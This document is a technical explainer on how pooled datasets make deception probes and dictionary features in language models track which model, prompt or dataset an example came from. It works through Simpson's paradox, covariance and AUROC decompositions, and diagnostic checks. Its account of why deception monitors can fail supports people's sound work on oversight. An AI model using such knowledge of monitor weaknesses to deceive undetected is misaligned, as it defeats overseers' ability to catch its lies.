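# How pooled datasets make probes and dictionary features detect group identity

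## Probes, dictionary features and the problem with pooled data

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal states, usually to detect something that the model's output does not show. Deception is a common target because a probe that could detect lies would be most useful when the text looked fine. Training a probe requires labelled examples with and without the behaviour. A single model may not supply enough of both, so researchers often pool examples from several models, training runs, prompts or datasets, which differ in many ways besides the behaviour.

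Suppose a team collects 1,000 honest answers from model A and 1,000 deceptive answers from model B, and records the internal state behind each one. It trains a probe on most of these states and tests it on the rest, and the probe sorts the held-out answers almost perfectly. The probe may have learned to detect deception, but it would score just as well if it had only learned to tell model B's internal states from model A's, because every deceptive answer came from model B. Collecting ten thousand more answers in the same way would not help, because the labels "deceptive" and "from model B" would still agree on every answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls complete agreement between candidate labels perfect aliasing. It studies a probe that researchers fit only on contexts where the model should answer truthfully. In those contexts, the true answer is always the answer the task prescribes,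 so the data are equally consistent with a probe for truth and a probe for the prescribed answer.

### Activations, probes and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how a probe works. Suppose the average activation is (1, 1) for the honest answers and (3, 1) for the deceptive answers.

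The simplest probe, the difference-of-means probe, subtracts one average from the other, which gives the direction (2, 0). It scores a new activation by multiplying it by this direction entry by entry and adding the results, so (2.5, 4) scores 5, while (1.2, 0) scores 2.4 and looks more honest. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses this probe as a baseline under the name mass-mean probe. Logistic regression, the other standard choice, learns a weight vector *w* and a bias *b* from the labelled examples. It outputs a probability of deception, σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *h* is the activation and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. With *w* = (1.5, −1) and *b* = −1, the activation (2, 1) gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73.

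The gap between the average activations of two groups is the between-group mean difference. Neither method has information about its cause. If a quirk of model B's training shifts its activations two units to the right of model A's, subtracting model A's average from model B's still gives (2, 0).

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active parts. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a form in which an encoder turns the activation *x* into *z* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *z* has far more entries than *x*. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the size of the entries, and the second penalty pushes most entries to zero. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of robot-control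 models, instead enforces sparsity directly by keeping only the 64 largest of 2,048 entries. A decoder then multiplies each nonzero entry by a fixed direction, called a dictionary feature, and adds up the results. For example, an activation might be rebuilt as 4 times a direction that responds to French text plus 1.5 times one that responds to questions, with every other feature at zero. A crosscoder is a dictionary of the same kind trained on the activations of two models, or two layers, at once. Researchers use it to find what differs between them.

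Researchers use labels after the features are learned, to rank them by how well each one predicts the label. Yan and colleagues correlated about 262,000 features with how far a model had got in its training to play the board game Diplomacy. A set that large probably contains features that respond to the source of an example, and those features will rank high if the source predicts the label.

The usual measure of a probe or feature is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three deceptive answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The deceptive answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. People take probes seriously as monitors because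 of results like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), which *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites. Their probes, trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception outside the training data.

### Groups

A group is the source of an example, and a pooled dataset combines examples from several groups and treats them as one. Group identity is the information in an activation that reveals which group the example came from, and activations usually contain plenty of it.

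The groups in a pooled dataset can be different models, but they can also be copies of one model that were trained differently. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) produced 36 fine-tunes of a single base model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training data came from five domains, such as medicine and code. A simple classifier predicted the domain from each fine-tune's activations on a fixed set of inputs. For fine-tunes made from datasets that were not used to train the classifier, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A probe on pooled data would have an easier task, because it would only need to recognise particular fine-tunes from examples of them.

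In reinforcement learning, the groups are nested. Yan and colleagues had two training runs, one that improved the model's play and one that did not. Each run had 25 steps, with 8 batches of 16 games per step, and the games in a batch shared a random seed for the other players. Differences at any of these levels can affect the transcripts. The study's main sample comes only from the successful run, so differences between the runs can't affect its correlations. "Policy" often means the model at one point in a training run, so transcripts from two policies belong to two groups.

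Prompts form groups even when all the data come from one model. A common way to build deception probes is to instruct the model to be honest in half the examples and to deceive in the other half. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variance in how well such probes performed. They conclude that the instruction pairs capture an intent to deceive. But a probe that detected the wording of the instructions would also depend on the choice of prompt, so the figure alone does not show whether the probes detect intent or wording. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) includes a more direct check, which compared probe scores between pairs of responses to different prompts. In one of its models, the scores differed as much when both responses had the same label as when only one was flagged as deceptive, so changing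 the prompt alone moved the score as much as changing the label too.

The source dataset is a group for similar reasons. If the lies come from role-play scenarios and the honest answers from trivia questions, topic and format will separate them. Finally, when a dataset holds several attempts at each problem, the problem is a group. Bulut (2026) pointed out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that a probe that predicts early in a chain of reasoning whether the model will get the answer right can score well by detecting how hard the problem is. A difficulty measure that used none of the reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.873 on 192,000 DeepSeek-R1 outputs. This is close to a group-only baseline, which is the score of a predictor given only an example's group.

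### Simpson's paradox and Yule's association paradox

Pooling data can change the association between two variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines the paradox as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides the population into subpopulations. Karl Pearson described the phenomenon in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903, but its name comes from a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson.

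The best-known example is medical. *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (1986) reported success in 78% of patients who had open surgery for kidney stones and in 83% of those who had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small puncture in the skin. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson’s Paradox in Clinical Research*, give the same results by size of stone:

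| | Open surgery | Percutaneous nephrolithotomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stones under 2 cm | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Stones of 2 cm or more | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

Open surgery did better on both small and large stones but worse overall, because more of its cases were large stones, which are harder to treat. Large stones made up 75% of the open-surgery cases but only 23% of the others. Each overall rate is an average of the two rates above it, weighted by the share of patients with each stone size, so the difference in the bottom row partly reflects stone size.

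Full reversals like this are probably not very common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports simulations by Pavlides and Perlman (2009) that put the chance of one in a randomly drawn table at 3% or less. Probing more often runs into a special case called Yule's association paradox, in which an association appears in the pooled data but is absent from every group. In the encyclopedia's example, people who sleep in their clothes tend to wake up with headaches, but among people who drank the same amount the night before, sleeping in clothes makes no difference. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect with seven records. Three belong to a group where the outcome never occurs and four to a group where it always does. A second attribute therefore cannot matter inside either group, yet across all seven records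 the outcome occurs in two of the four cases with one value of that attribute and in two of the three with the other.

The same thing can happen to a dictionary feature. Suppose model A gives 100 answers, 10 of them deceptive, and model B gives 100 answers, 90 of them deceptive. Suppose also that a feature fires on 10% of model A's answers and 90% of model B's, whether or not the answer is deceptive.

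| | Fires on deceptive answers | Fires on honest answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 |
| Model B | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 |
| Both models | 82 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

In the pooled data, this looks like a good deception feature, with an AUROC of 0.82. Its within-group AUROC, which counts only pairs of answers from the same model, is exactly 0.5. If the two models had lied equally often, the pooled association would have vanished too. With 50 lies each, the feature would fire on 50 of the 100 deceptive answers and 50 of the 100 honest ones. This follows from a general theorem, given in the encyclopedia, that neither a reversal nor Yule's version can occur when the grouping variable is uncorrelated with one of the two variables being studied.

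The table describes a crossed design, in which both labels occur in both groups. The false association still arose, but a researcher could detect it using pairs of examples that come from the same group and have different labels. The 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive answers contain no such pairs, so the within-group AUROC is undefined.

Bulut gives an example from real data. He closely reconstructed a published probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of the model's reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.849 on pooled data but 0.496 when he compared only attempts at the same problem.

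### Three claims a probe result can support

People use a high AUROC to support three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that activations predict the label in this dataset. A stronger claim is that the model's activations represent the property itself, such as deception. The strongest is that this representation drives the behaviour, so changing it would change what the model does. Pooling can undermine each claim in a different way.

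*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) describes an experiment that is close to the case of models A and B and relevant to all three. Zolfaghari made two LoRA fine-tunes of each of five models, one trained on correct answers to questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. Probes then separated the activations of the "honest" fine-tunes from those of the "dishonest" ones with an AUROC of at least 0.9997.

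The figure accurately describes prediction in that dataset, whatever the probe was detecting. Pooling does no harm here as long as new examples come from the same mixture of groups. But a deployed monitor would typically watch one model that sometimes lies. Group identity is constant in that case, so the feature in the table above would be useless for detecting the model's lies.

The claim about representation is the most affected, because group identity could explain the whole result. Zolfaghari tested this with control fine-tunes, models trained in the same way on data that lack the property of interest. Two of them, trained on random subsets unrelated to honesty, were about as easy to tell apart as the honest and dishonest pair, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. Zolfaghari finds it somewhat reassuring that the direction separating the controls was nearly at right angles to the honesty direction,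 but this seems to be weak evidence that the probes detect honesty. If every fine-tuning run shifts activations in its own arbitrary direction, the differences between two unrelated pairs of runs should be nearly at right angles even if neither difference reflects honesty. The probes also transferred well to a second set of questions in four of the five models, but probes that detected only which fine-tune produced the activations would transfer too.

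Differences in the prompts can also explain a probe's accuracy. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model to predict which prompts would derail its responses, and got a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87 (chance is 0.5). The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a small model that never produced such responses. Much of the signal was therefore in the text of the prompts, which were more ambiguous in the cases that went wrong.

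Even a probe that tracks the property may be detecting a by-product of the behaviour, so the causal claim needs an intervention. Zolfaghari tried one, adding the dishonesty direction to the honest models' activations as they wrote. The rate of wrong answers did not rise steadily with the amount added, and many of the sampled outputs broke down into repeated strings, so the experiment was inconclusive. With pooled data, a researcher who picks the direction with the highest AUROC may end up testing a marker of model identity. But it could also be a mistake to rule out a direction because it separates the models. The training that made model B deceptive also made it different from model A, and that difference may contain the mechanism the researcher is looking for.

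## How a difference between group means becomes a strong feature

In the 200 answers discussed earlier, model B told 90 of the 100 lies and gave 10 of the 100 honest answers, and model A supplied the rest. A feature that ignored deception looked like a deception detector in these data. With the same split, a feature can look like a deception detector even if its value goes down when either model lies.

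To see how, take a single number *x* from each activation and suppose that

*x* = *a*·*y* + *b*·*g* + noise

where *y* is 1 for a deceptive answer and 0 for an honest one, and *g* is 1 for model B and 0 for model A. The noise is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and has nothing to do with *y* or *g*. The number *a* is the effect of deception within either model, and *b* is the gap between the two models for answers of the same kind. Let *a* = −0.2 and *b* = 2, so that lying lowers *x* a little and coming from model B raises it a lot.

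### The pooled difference of means

Write *q*₁ for model B's share of the deceptive answers (0.9) and *q*₀ for its share of the honest ones (0.1). The average *x* among deceptive answers is *a* + *b*·*q*₁ = −0.2 + 1.8 = 1.6. Among honest answers it is *b*·*q*₀ = 0.2. Subtracting one from the other gives the pooled difference of means:

*a* + *b*(*q*₁ − *q*₀) = −0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.4

A difference-of-means probe trained on the pooled answers would therefore score answers with a high *x* as more deceptive, although a high *x* is weak evidence of honesty within each model. The kidney-stone figures show the same kind of reversal.

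The error term *b*(*q*₁ − *q*₀) is zero if the models have the same activations (*b* = 0) or if model B supplies the same share of both labels (*q*₁ = *q*₀). But when *b* is much larger than *a*, even a small imbalance can distort the result. If model B told 55% of the lies and gave 45% of the honest answers, the two terms would cancel and *x* would appear to have no connection with deception. At 60% and 40%, which many people would accept as roughly balanced, the difference would be +0.2, the same size as *a* but with the opposite sign.

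### The law of total covariance

The formula above assumes two groups and a fixed effect of deception. The law of total covariance needs neither assumption:

Cov(*X*, *Y*) = E[Cov(*X*, *Y* | *G*)] + Cov(E[*X* | *G*], E[*Y* | *G*])

The first term is the covariance between activation and label within each group, averaged across groups. The second is the covariance between the groups' average activations and their rates of deception. The second term would stay the same if every answer from a group had that group's average activation.

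The proof starts from the definition Cov(*X*, *Y*) = E[*XY*] − E[*X*]E[*Y*]. Within a group, the same definition gives E[*XY* | *G*] = Cov(*X*, *Y* | *G*) + E[*X* | *G*]E[*Y* | *G*]. Averaging over the groups shows that E[*XY*] equals the average within-group covariance plus the average product of the group means. Subtracting E[*X*]E[*Y*] from both sides turns the left side into Cov(*X*, *Y*) and the average product into the covariance of the group means.

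For a label that is 0 or 1, the covariance equals the difference of means times *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of positive examples. In the example that is 1.4 × 0.25 = 0.35, and it splits up as follows:

- Within each model, the label has variance 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the first term is −0.2 × 0.09 = −0.018.
- The average *x* is 1.82 for model B and −0.02 for model A, and their rates of deception are 0.9 and 0.1. For two groups of equal size, the covariance of the means is a quarter of the product of the two gaps, 0.25 × 1.84 × 0.8 = 0.368.

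The between-group term is about twenty times the size of the within-group term and has the opposite sign. Subtracting each model's average activation from the activations for its answers would make the between-group term zero. The label imbalance also shrinks the within-group term, which is the one a researcher wants. If each model had lied half the time, the label variance within models would have been 0.25 and the within-group term −0.05. Under perfect aliasing, the label doesn't vary within a group, so the within-group term is zero and all of the covariance comes from the difference between groups.

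### How AUROC splits into pairs

AUROC compares each of the 100 deceptive answers with each of the 100 honest ones, 10,000 pairs in all. If the expected activations of the two answers in a pair differ by *d*, the deceptive one scores higher with probability Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The √2 appears because both answers contribute noise.

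| Deceptive answer from | Honest answer from | Pairs | Expected gap in *x* | Chance that the deceptive answer scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model B | Model A | 8,100 | +1.8 | 0.898 |
| Model A | Model A | 900 | −0.2 | 0.444 |
| Model B | Model B | 900 | −0.2 | 0.444 |
| Model A | Model B | 100 | −2.2 | 0.060 |

Weighting the rows by number of pairs gives a pooled AUROC of 0.81. The within-group AUROC is 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Most of the pooled figure comes from the first row, where the probe only has to detect that the two answers came from different models.

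*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of biased labels in medical data, writes AUROC as a weighted sum of the same four terms. It takes the name for the cross-group terms, xAUC, from Kallus and Zhou (2019). Collecting the terms into two gives a shorter form, which Bulut applies to reasoning traces:

pooled AUROC = λ·within + (1 − λ)·between

Here λ is the share of positive-negative pairs that come from the same group. In the example, λ is 1,800/10,000 = 0.18 and the between-group AUROC is 0.888, so the formula gives 0.18 × 0.444 + 0.82 × 0.888 = 0.81. A score that encodes only the model's name, 1 for model B and 0 for model A, orders 8,100 pairs correctly, gets 100 wrong and ties on the other 1,800. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. This is the group-only baseline for these data, and it is higher than the activation's 0.81.

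λ is often small. For any number of groups, it equals

λ = Σ *s*²·π(1 − π) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

where the sum runs over groups, *s* is a group's share of the data, π is its rate of deception and *p* is the overall rate. With ten equally large groups that lie equally often, λ is 0.1, so nine pairs in ten compare answers from different groups. If every group has only one label, λ is 0 and the pooled AUROC contains no within-group comparisons.

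This arithmetic can also make a detector that works well within groups look weak on pooled data. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) gives an example in which the groups are numbered and each item's score is 4 × (group number) + label. The score separates the labels perfectly within every group. When a positive and a negative come from different groups, the one from the higher-numbered group scores higher, so the ranking is right only half the time if labels are balanced. The pooled AUROC is 0.75 with two equal groups and 0.55 with ten. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise warns that an overall AUROC of 0.5 can conceal discrimination within subgroups.

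Pooling can also change which of two methods looks better. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, tested confidence scores on four question sets, with the share of correct answers ranging from about 0.4 to over 0.8. One score measured how widely a model's sampled answers spread out, and another measured how closely its reasoning matched the images and sounds in the question. For answers from a Gemini model, the first score had a higher AUROC on the pooled questions (0.637 against 0.612) but a lower average AUROC over the four sets (0.602 against 0.610). These gaps are small, but Movahhedrad and colleagues found the same kind of reversal repeatedly when they compared 35 uncertainty scores in pairs on 11,019 saved answers from the language model Stable LM 2 12B. In 66 comparisons, one score did better on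 each of four tasks in held-out data but did worse on some mixture of the tasks.

Mixing datasets can inflate a model's AUROC. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) varied the share of test examinations from each dataset. For a model that ignored the source, the AUROC should have followed a straight line as the mix changed, but for some mixtures the measured AUROC rose above that line. One dataset, OPTIMAM, supplied more of the cancers and also tended to get higher scores from the model, which is the pattern in the first row of the table above.

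### Many small shifts add up

A researcher who plotted one coordinate would probably notice a gap of two standard deviations between the group means. But a probe can combine gaps across an activation's many coordinates, even when each gap is too small to see on its own.

Suppose the mean activations of models A and B differ by 0.1 standard deviations in each of *n* coordinates, with independent noise. Classifying by a single coordinate gives an AUROC of 0.53. Adding up the coordinates multiplies the gap by *n* but the noise only by √*n*, so the means end up 0.1√*n* standard deviations apart. The AUROC is 0.76 with 100 coordinates and 0.987 with 1,000. With 4,096, the width of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in several probing studies, it is above 0.9999. Noise in real activations is correlated, so the growth won't be this regular.

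The probe also has to learn the direction from data, but it needs few examples. With 100 answers from each model, the estimated gap in each coordinate has a standard error of 0.14, which is larger than the gap itself. But most of these errors cancel when the probe adds up 4,096 coordinates, so a difference-of-means probe would separate new answers from the two models with an AUROC above 0.99.

A real deception signal would add up in the same way, so high dimension does not favour group identity by itself. But separately trained models can differ in many coordinates for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Zolfaghari's control fine-tunes, trained on random subsets of data, were almost perfectly separable. In the worked example, as the probe gets better at identifying the model, its pooled AUROC rises from 0.81 towards the group-only baseline of 0.90, while its within-group AUROC need not improve.

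When a signal is spread this widely, deleting the few coordinates that reveal it most clearly does little to remove it. *On the (In)Significance of Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Datasets* (2025) reports that on one gene-expression dataset, 20 randomly chosen measurements (about 0.04% of the total) classified samples about as well as the full set. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found similar redundancy in a probe for malicious prompts. Removing 14 dictionary features whose usefulness depended on particular source datasets changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.001, because other features made up for them.

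### Why more data and random cross-validation do not help

More data reduces random error but does not remove the confound. With 200 answers, the pooled difference of 1.4 has a standard error of about 0.16. With 20,000 answers in the same proportions, the standard error falls to 0.016 but the estimate is still 1.4, so the researcher only becomes more confident that *x* goes up with deception.

Extra answers help if the comparison stays within models. The true within-model difference is −0.2. In the small dataset, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.24, because each model supplies only 10 examples of its rarer label. In the large dataset, the standard error is 0.024, which is small enough to establish the sign.

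In cross-validation, the researcher splits the data into folds and tests the probe on each fold after training it on the others. Random splitting gives every fold roughly the same mixture of models and labels. With five folds of 40 answers, each fold has about 20 deceptive answers, of which about 18 come from model B. The association between model and label is therefore about as strong in the test fold as in the training folds, so a probe that has learned to recognise model B still scores well. Cross-validation protects against memorising individual answers, but it doesn't detect a confound that is present in every fold.

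The cross-validated score holds for new answers from the same mixture but can be far off for any other mixture. On model B's answers alone, the probe's AUROC for detecting lies would be 0.44. If the models switched roles, so that model A told 90% of the lies and gave 10% of the honest answers, the AUROC would be 0.14.

*Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (Schuler and Schuler, 2026) shows how convincing a classifier's accuracy can look under a random split. Schuler and Schuler trained a neural network to tell mutant mice from controls using 5,814 skull scans pooled from 23 studies, and assigned scans to the training and test sets at random. The network was right on 87.2% of a balanced test set. A classifier given only the study each scan came from had a balanced accuracy of 87.4%.

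The overall AUROC was 0.927. It was 0.992 on studies that contributed only mutants or only controls, where the study determines the label, but 0.729 on the nine studies with both kinds of mice in the test set. Even the 0.729 figure includes many comparisons between mice from different studies. The network misclassified 68% of the controls from those nine studies as mutants, compared with 4% of the controls from studies that had no mutants. A network that had learned which studies mutants come from would produce roughly these results.

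A second network had to name the mutated gene, and 18 of its 20 errors were between mutations from the same study and the same strain of mouse. Because individual studies tend to examine related genes, the network often confused genes from the same family, which made its errors look like biological insight. A probe for deception could be misleading in the same way if the answers it confused came from similar prompts in one source dataset.

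For language models, Fomin compared random cross-validation with a stricter split that leaves out a whole dataset at a time. The probes classified prompts as malicious or benign, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. After he merged two very similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so recognising the dataset was often enough to get the label right. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in random five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was absent from training. The gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four models. Some of it may be due to kinds of attack that appear only in the left-out dataset, rather than to group identity. But a classifier identified the source dataset from the Llama model's raw activations 89.1% of the time, so the activations did contain the information needed for the shortcut.

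A probe's AUROC can be statistically significant even if the probe only detects group identity. A standard permutation test shuffles the labels many times and checks whether the real AUROC is higher than the AUROCs from shuffled labels. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) analyses this test for medical data with many recordings from each person, where a classifier can do well by recognising people it has already seen. Shuffling the labels of individual recordings breaks the label's link to the person as well as to the disease, so a significant result means that the classifier has learned to recognise the disease, the people or both. Shuffling the labels of individual answers has the same problem when the groups are models.

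### Difference of means and logistic regression

Logistic regression can behave differently from a difference-of-means probe. The size of the difference depends on regularisation, a penalty on large weights that researchers usually add. With this penalty, logistic regression minimises the average prediction error plus *c*‖*w*‖², where *w* is the weight vector and *c* sets the penalty's strength.

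When *c* is very large, the weights stay close to zero and the predicted probability stays close to 0.5 for every answer. Training then adds every deceptive activation to the weights and subtracts every honest one, scaling each by about the same amount. With equal numbers of each label, the resulting direction is the difference of means. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) proves a similar result for the support vector machine, a related linear classifier.

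With a weaker penalty, logistic regression accounts for how the coordinates vary together. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, show that with unlimited data and the same covariance matrix Σ in both classes, it finds the direction Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class averages. Intermediate penalties give directions between this one and the plain difference in averages, μ₁ − μ₀. For a closely related method, regularized linear discriminant analysis, *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization* (2019) gives the direction as (*C* + *c*I)⁻¹μ, where *C* is the covariance matrix, μ is proportional to the difference between the class averages and I is the identity matrix. When *c* is large, *c*I is much larger than *C*, and the direction approaches that of μ.

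The choice can change the sign of a weight. Add a second coordinate to the worked example that equals *g* exactly, so that the activation contains a clean record of which model produced it. With plenty of data and almost no penalty, logistic regression gives the following probe:

| Probe | Weight on *x* | Weight on *g* | Pooled AUROC | Within-group AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
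| Logistic regression, almost no penalty | −0.2 | 4.79 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Model's name only | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Most of the weight on *g* comes from the odds of deception, which are 9 to 1 for model B and 1 to 9 for model A. The logarithms of these odds differ by 4.39. The other 0.40 of the weight cancels the effect of *g* on *x*. Because *g* accounts for the difference between the models, *x* gets its correct weight of −0.2.

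So logistic regression has corrected the sign of *x*, but the probe is still almost entirely a detector of model B. Its pooled AUROC is only 0.01 higher than what the model's name alone achieves. The correction also depends on *g* being recorded without noise. If *g* were noisy, *x* would still carry extra information about the model, and the weight on *x* would move back towards the wrong sign. Increasing the penalty has the same effect, because in the limit the probe's direction becomes the difference of means.

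Real probing datasets often have fewer examples than coordinates. Two hundred activations with 4,096 entries each will almost always be linearly separable, however a researcher labels them. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) explains that when the data are separable, logistic regression becomes the maximum-margin classifier as its penalty shrinks to zero. This classifier puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

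A maximum-margin classifier can use group identity even when it could classify every example without it, because doing so can widen the gap between the classes. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for every deceptive answer and −1 for every honest one, and a second coordinate is +3 for model B and −3 for model A. If all the deceptive answers come from model B and all the honest ones from model A, the first coordinate alone separates the classes by a gap of 2. Weighting the coordinates 1 to 3 widens the gap to √40, or about 6.3, so the classifier gives three times as much weight to model identity as to deception.

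Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use group features even when group and label are far from perfectly aliased. Their result concerns the examples nearest the boundary of the best classifier that uses only the concept's own features. If other features also separate those few examples by label, the maximum-margin probe will give those features some weight. A crossed design therefore doesn't guarantee a probe that ignores group, because group and label may still line up among the examples nearest the boundary.

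Marks and Tegmark nevertheless recommend the difference of means for finding a direction that represents truth. Their argument is sound when a second feature varies independently of truth but its direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from this feature, while the difference of means averages the feature out. In the notation of the worked example, independence means *q*₁ = *q*₀. Pooled data often violate this condition, and the difference of means then includes the second feature in proportion to the imbalance.

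The two methods often agree closely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. For compassion, the averages were 0.99 on a Llama model and 0.98 on a Qwen model. For honesty, they were 0.94 and 0.80, and the authors attribute the lower figure to greater overlap between the two classes in Qwen. With pooled data, such agreement is weak evidence that the direction is real, because both methods would also agree on a large gap between the models.

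## Checking a pooled dataset for group identity

Group identity distorts a pooled comparison only if the groups differ in both their activations and their labels, so a researcher should check for both differences before trusting a probe. Checking the labels first makes sense because it requires only a record of where each example came from.

### Tabulate the label by group

Suppose a team pools 800 answers from two models, some to trivia questions and some from role-play scenarios.

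| Source | Deceptive | Honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A, trivia | 0 | 300 |
| Model A, role-play | 60 | 40 |
| Model B, trivia | 40 | 60 |
| Model B, role-play | 300 | 0 |

The dataset has 400 deceptive and 400 honest answers, but 600 of the 800 come from sources with only one label, and only 4,800 of the 160,000 deceptive-honest pairs (3%) share a source. A table that splits the answers only by model would hide most of this problem. It would show 60 deceptive and 340 honest answers for model A and the reverse for model B. A quarter of the pairs would then seem to be fair comparisons because both answers come from the same model, but most of those pairs compare a role-play answer with a trivia answer.

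The table should therefore use the finest groups recorded: the model, training run, prompt template, source dataset and problem, since a problem's difficulty can predict the label. Schuler and Schuler found that grouping by study and mouse strain was not always fine enough. In one set of mice from the same study and strain, the number of altered copies of the gene (one or two) distinguished some mutations almost completely.

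When there are many groups, conditional entropy summarizes the table in one number, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the group is known. It is zero under perfect aliasing. In Schuler and Schuler's data, knowing the study reduced uncertainty about the mutated gene by 69%, from 3.86 bits to 1.21. In the 200-answer example, knowing the model reduces uncertainty about the label from 1 bit to 0.47.

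Schuler and Schuler put this check first because some standard tests for confounding, such as shuffling labels within each source, need sources that contain both labels. If no source has both, the team needs new data. The table shows only that a probe could use the association between group and label, not whether it does.

### Score a group-only baseline

The next step is to measure how well a predictor would do if it knew only the group. This predictor scores each test example with the rate of deception among the training examples from the same group, and the researcher computes the AUROC of those scores. The rates have to come from the training data because, if each group is a problem with two or three attempts, a rate computed from the test examples would largely reveal their labels.

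With two groups, the baseline is ½ + (*q*₁ − *q*₀)/2, where *q*₁ and *q*₀ are one group's shares of the deceptive and the honest answers, and *q*₁ is the larger. For the 800 answers in the table, the baseline is 0.85 for a predictor given only the model that produced the answer, 0.90 for one given only whether the answer came from trivia or role-play, and 0.975 for one given both. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on these data would therefore do worse than a predictor given only those two labels.

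Medical researchers encountered this problem before language model researchers did. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A neural network trained on images from both had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

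Within each hospital, the network's AUROC was much lower, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. Networks trained on only one hospital's images had reached 0.802 and 0.750 on new images from the same hospital. So pooling the data produced a much higher overall AUROC without clearly improving pneumonia detection at either hospital. On images from the third system, Indiana University's, the pooled network scored 0.815, but the 95% interval is wide (0.745 to 0.885) because there were only 39 cases of pneumonia.

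If a probe scores below the baseline, it may still detect the property, but its pooled AUROC isn't evidence that it does. A probe that scores clearly above the baseline must be using something besides the recorded groups, but that could be a group nobody recorded. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and the pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8%, respectively. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which Zech and colleagues discovered only when they looked through the images by hand. A baseline that used only the hospital to predict pneumonia would not account for this difference between departments.

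### Train a classifier to predict the group

The two checks so far deal with the labels. A researcher can also check whether the activations reveal the group by training a classifier to predict the group from the same activations the probe uses.

When group and label are associated, a group classifier can score well just by detecting deception. In the 200-answer example, guessing model B for every deceptive answer and model A for every honest one would be right 90% of the time. An accuracy of 90% would therefore be little evidence that the classifier detects anything besides deception. Training and testing it on honest answers alone removes this ambiguity.

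When there are many groups, knowing an example's label is less help in guessing its group. Fomin's classifier identified the source dataset of a prompt from dictionary features with 96.6% accuracy. Always guessing the largest dataset with the prompt's label, malicious or not, would be right only about 23% of the time. Raw activations from the same layer gave 86.4% accuracy, so breaking the activations into dictionary features did not hide their source.

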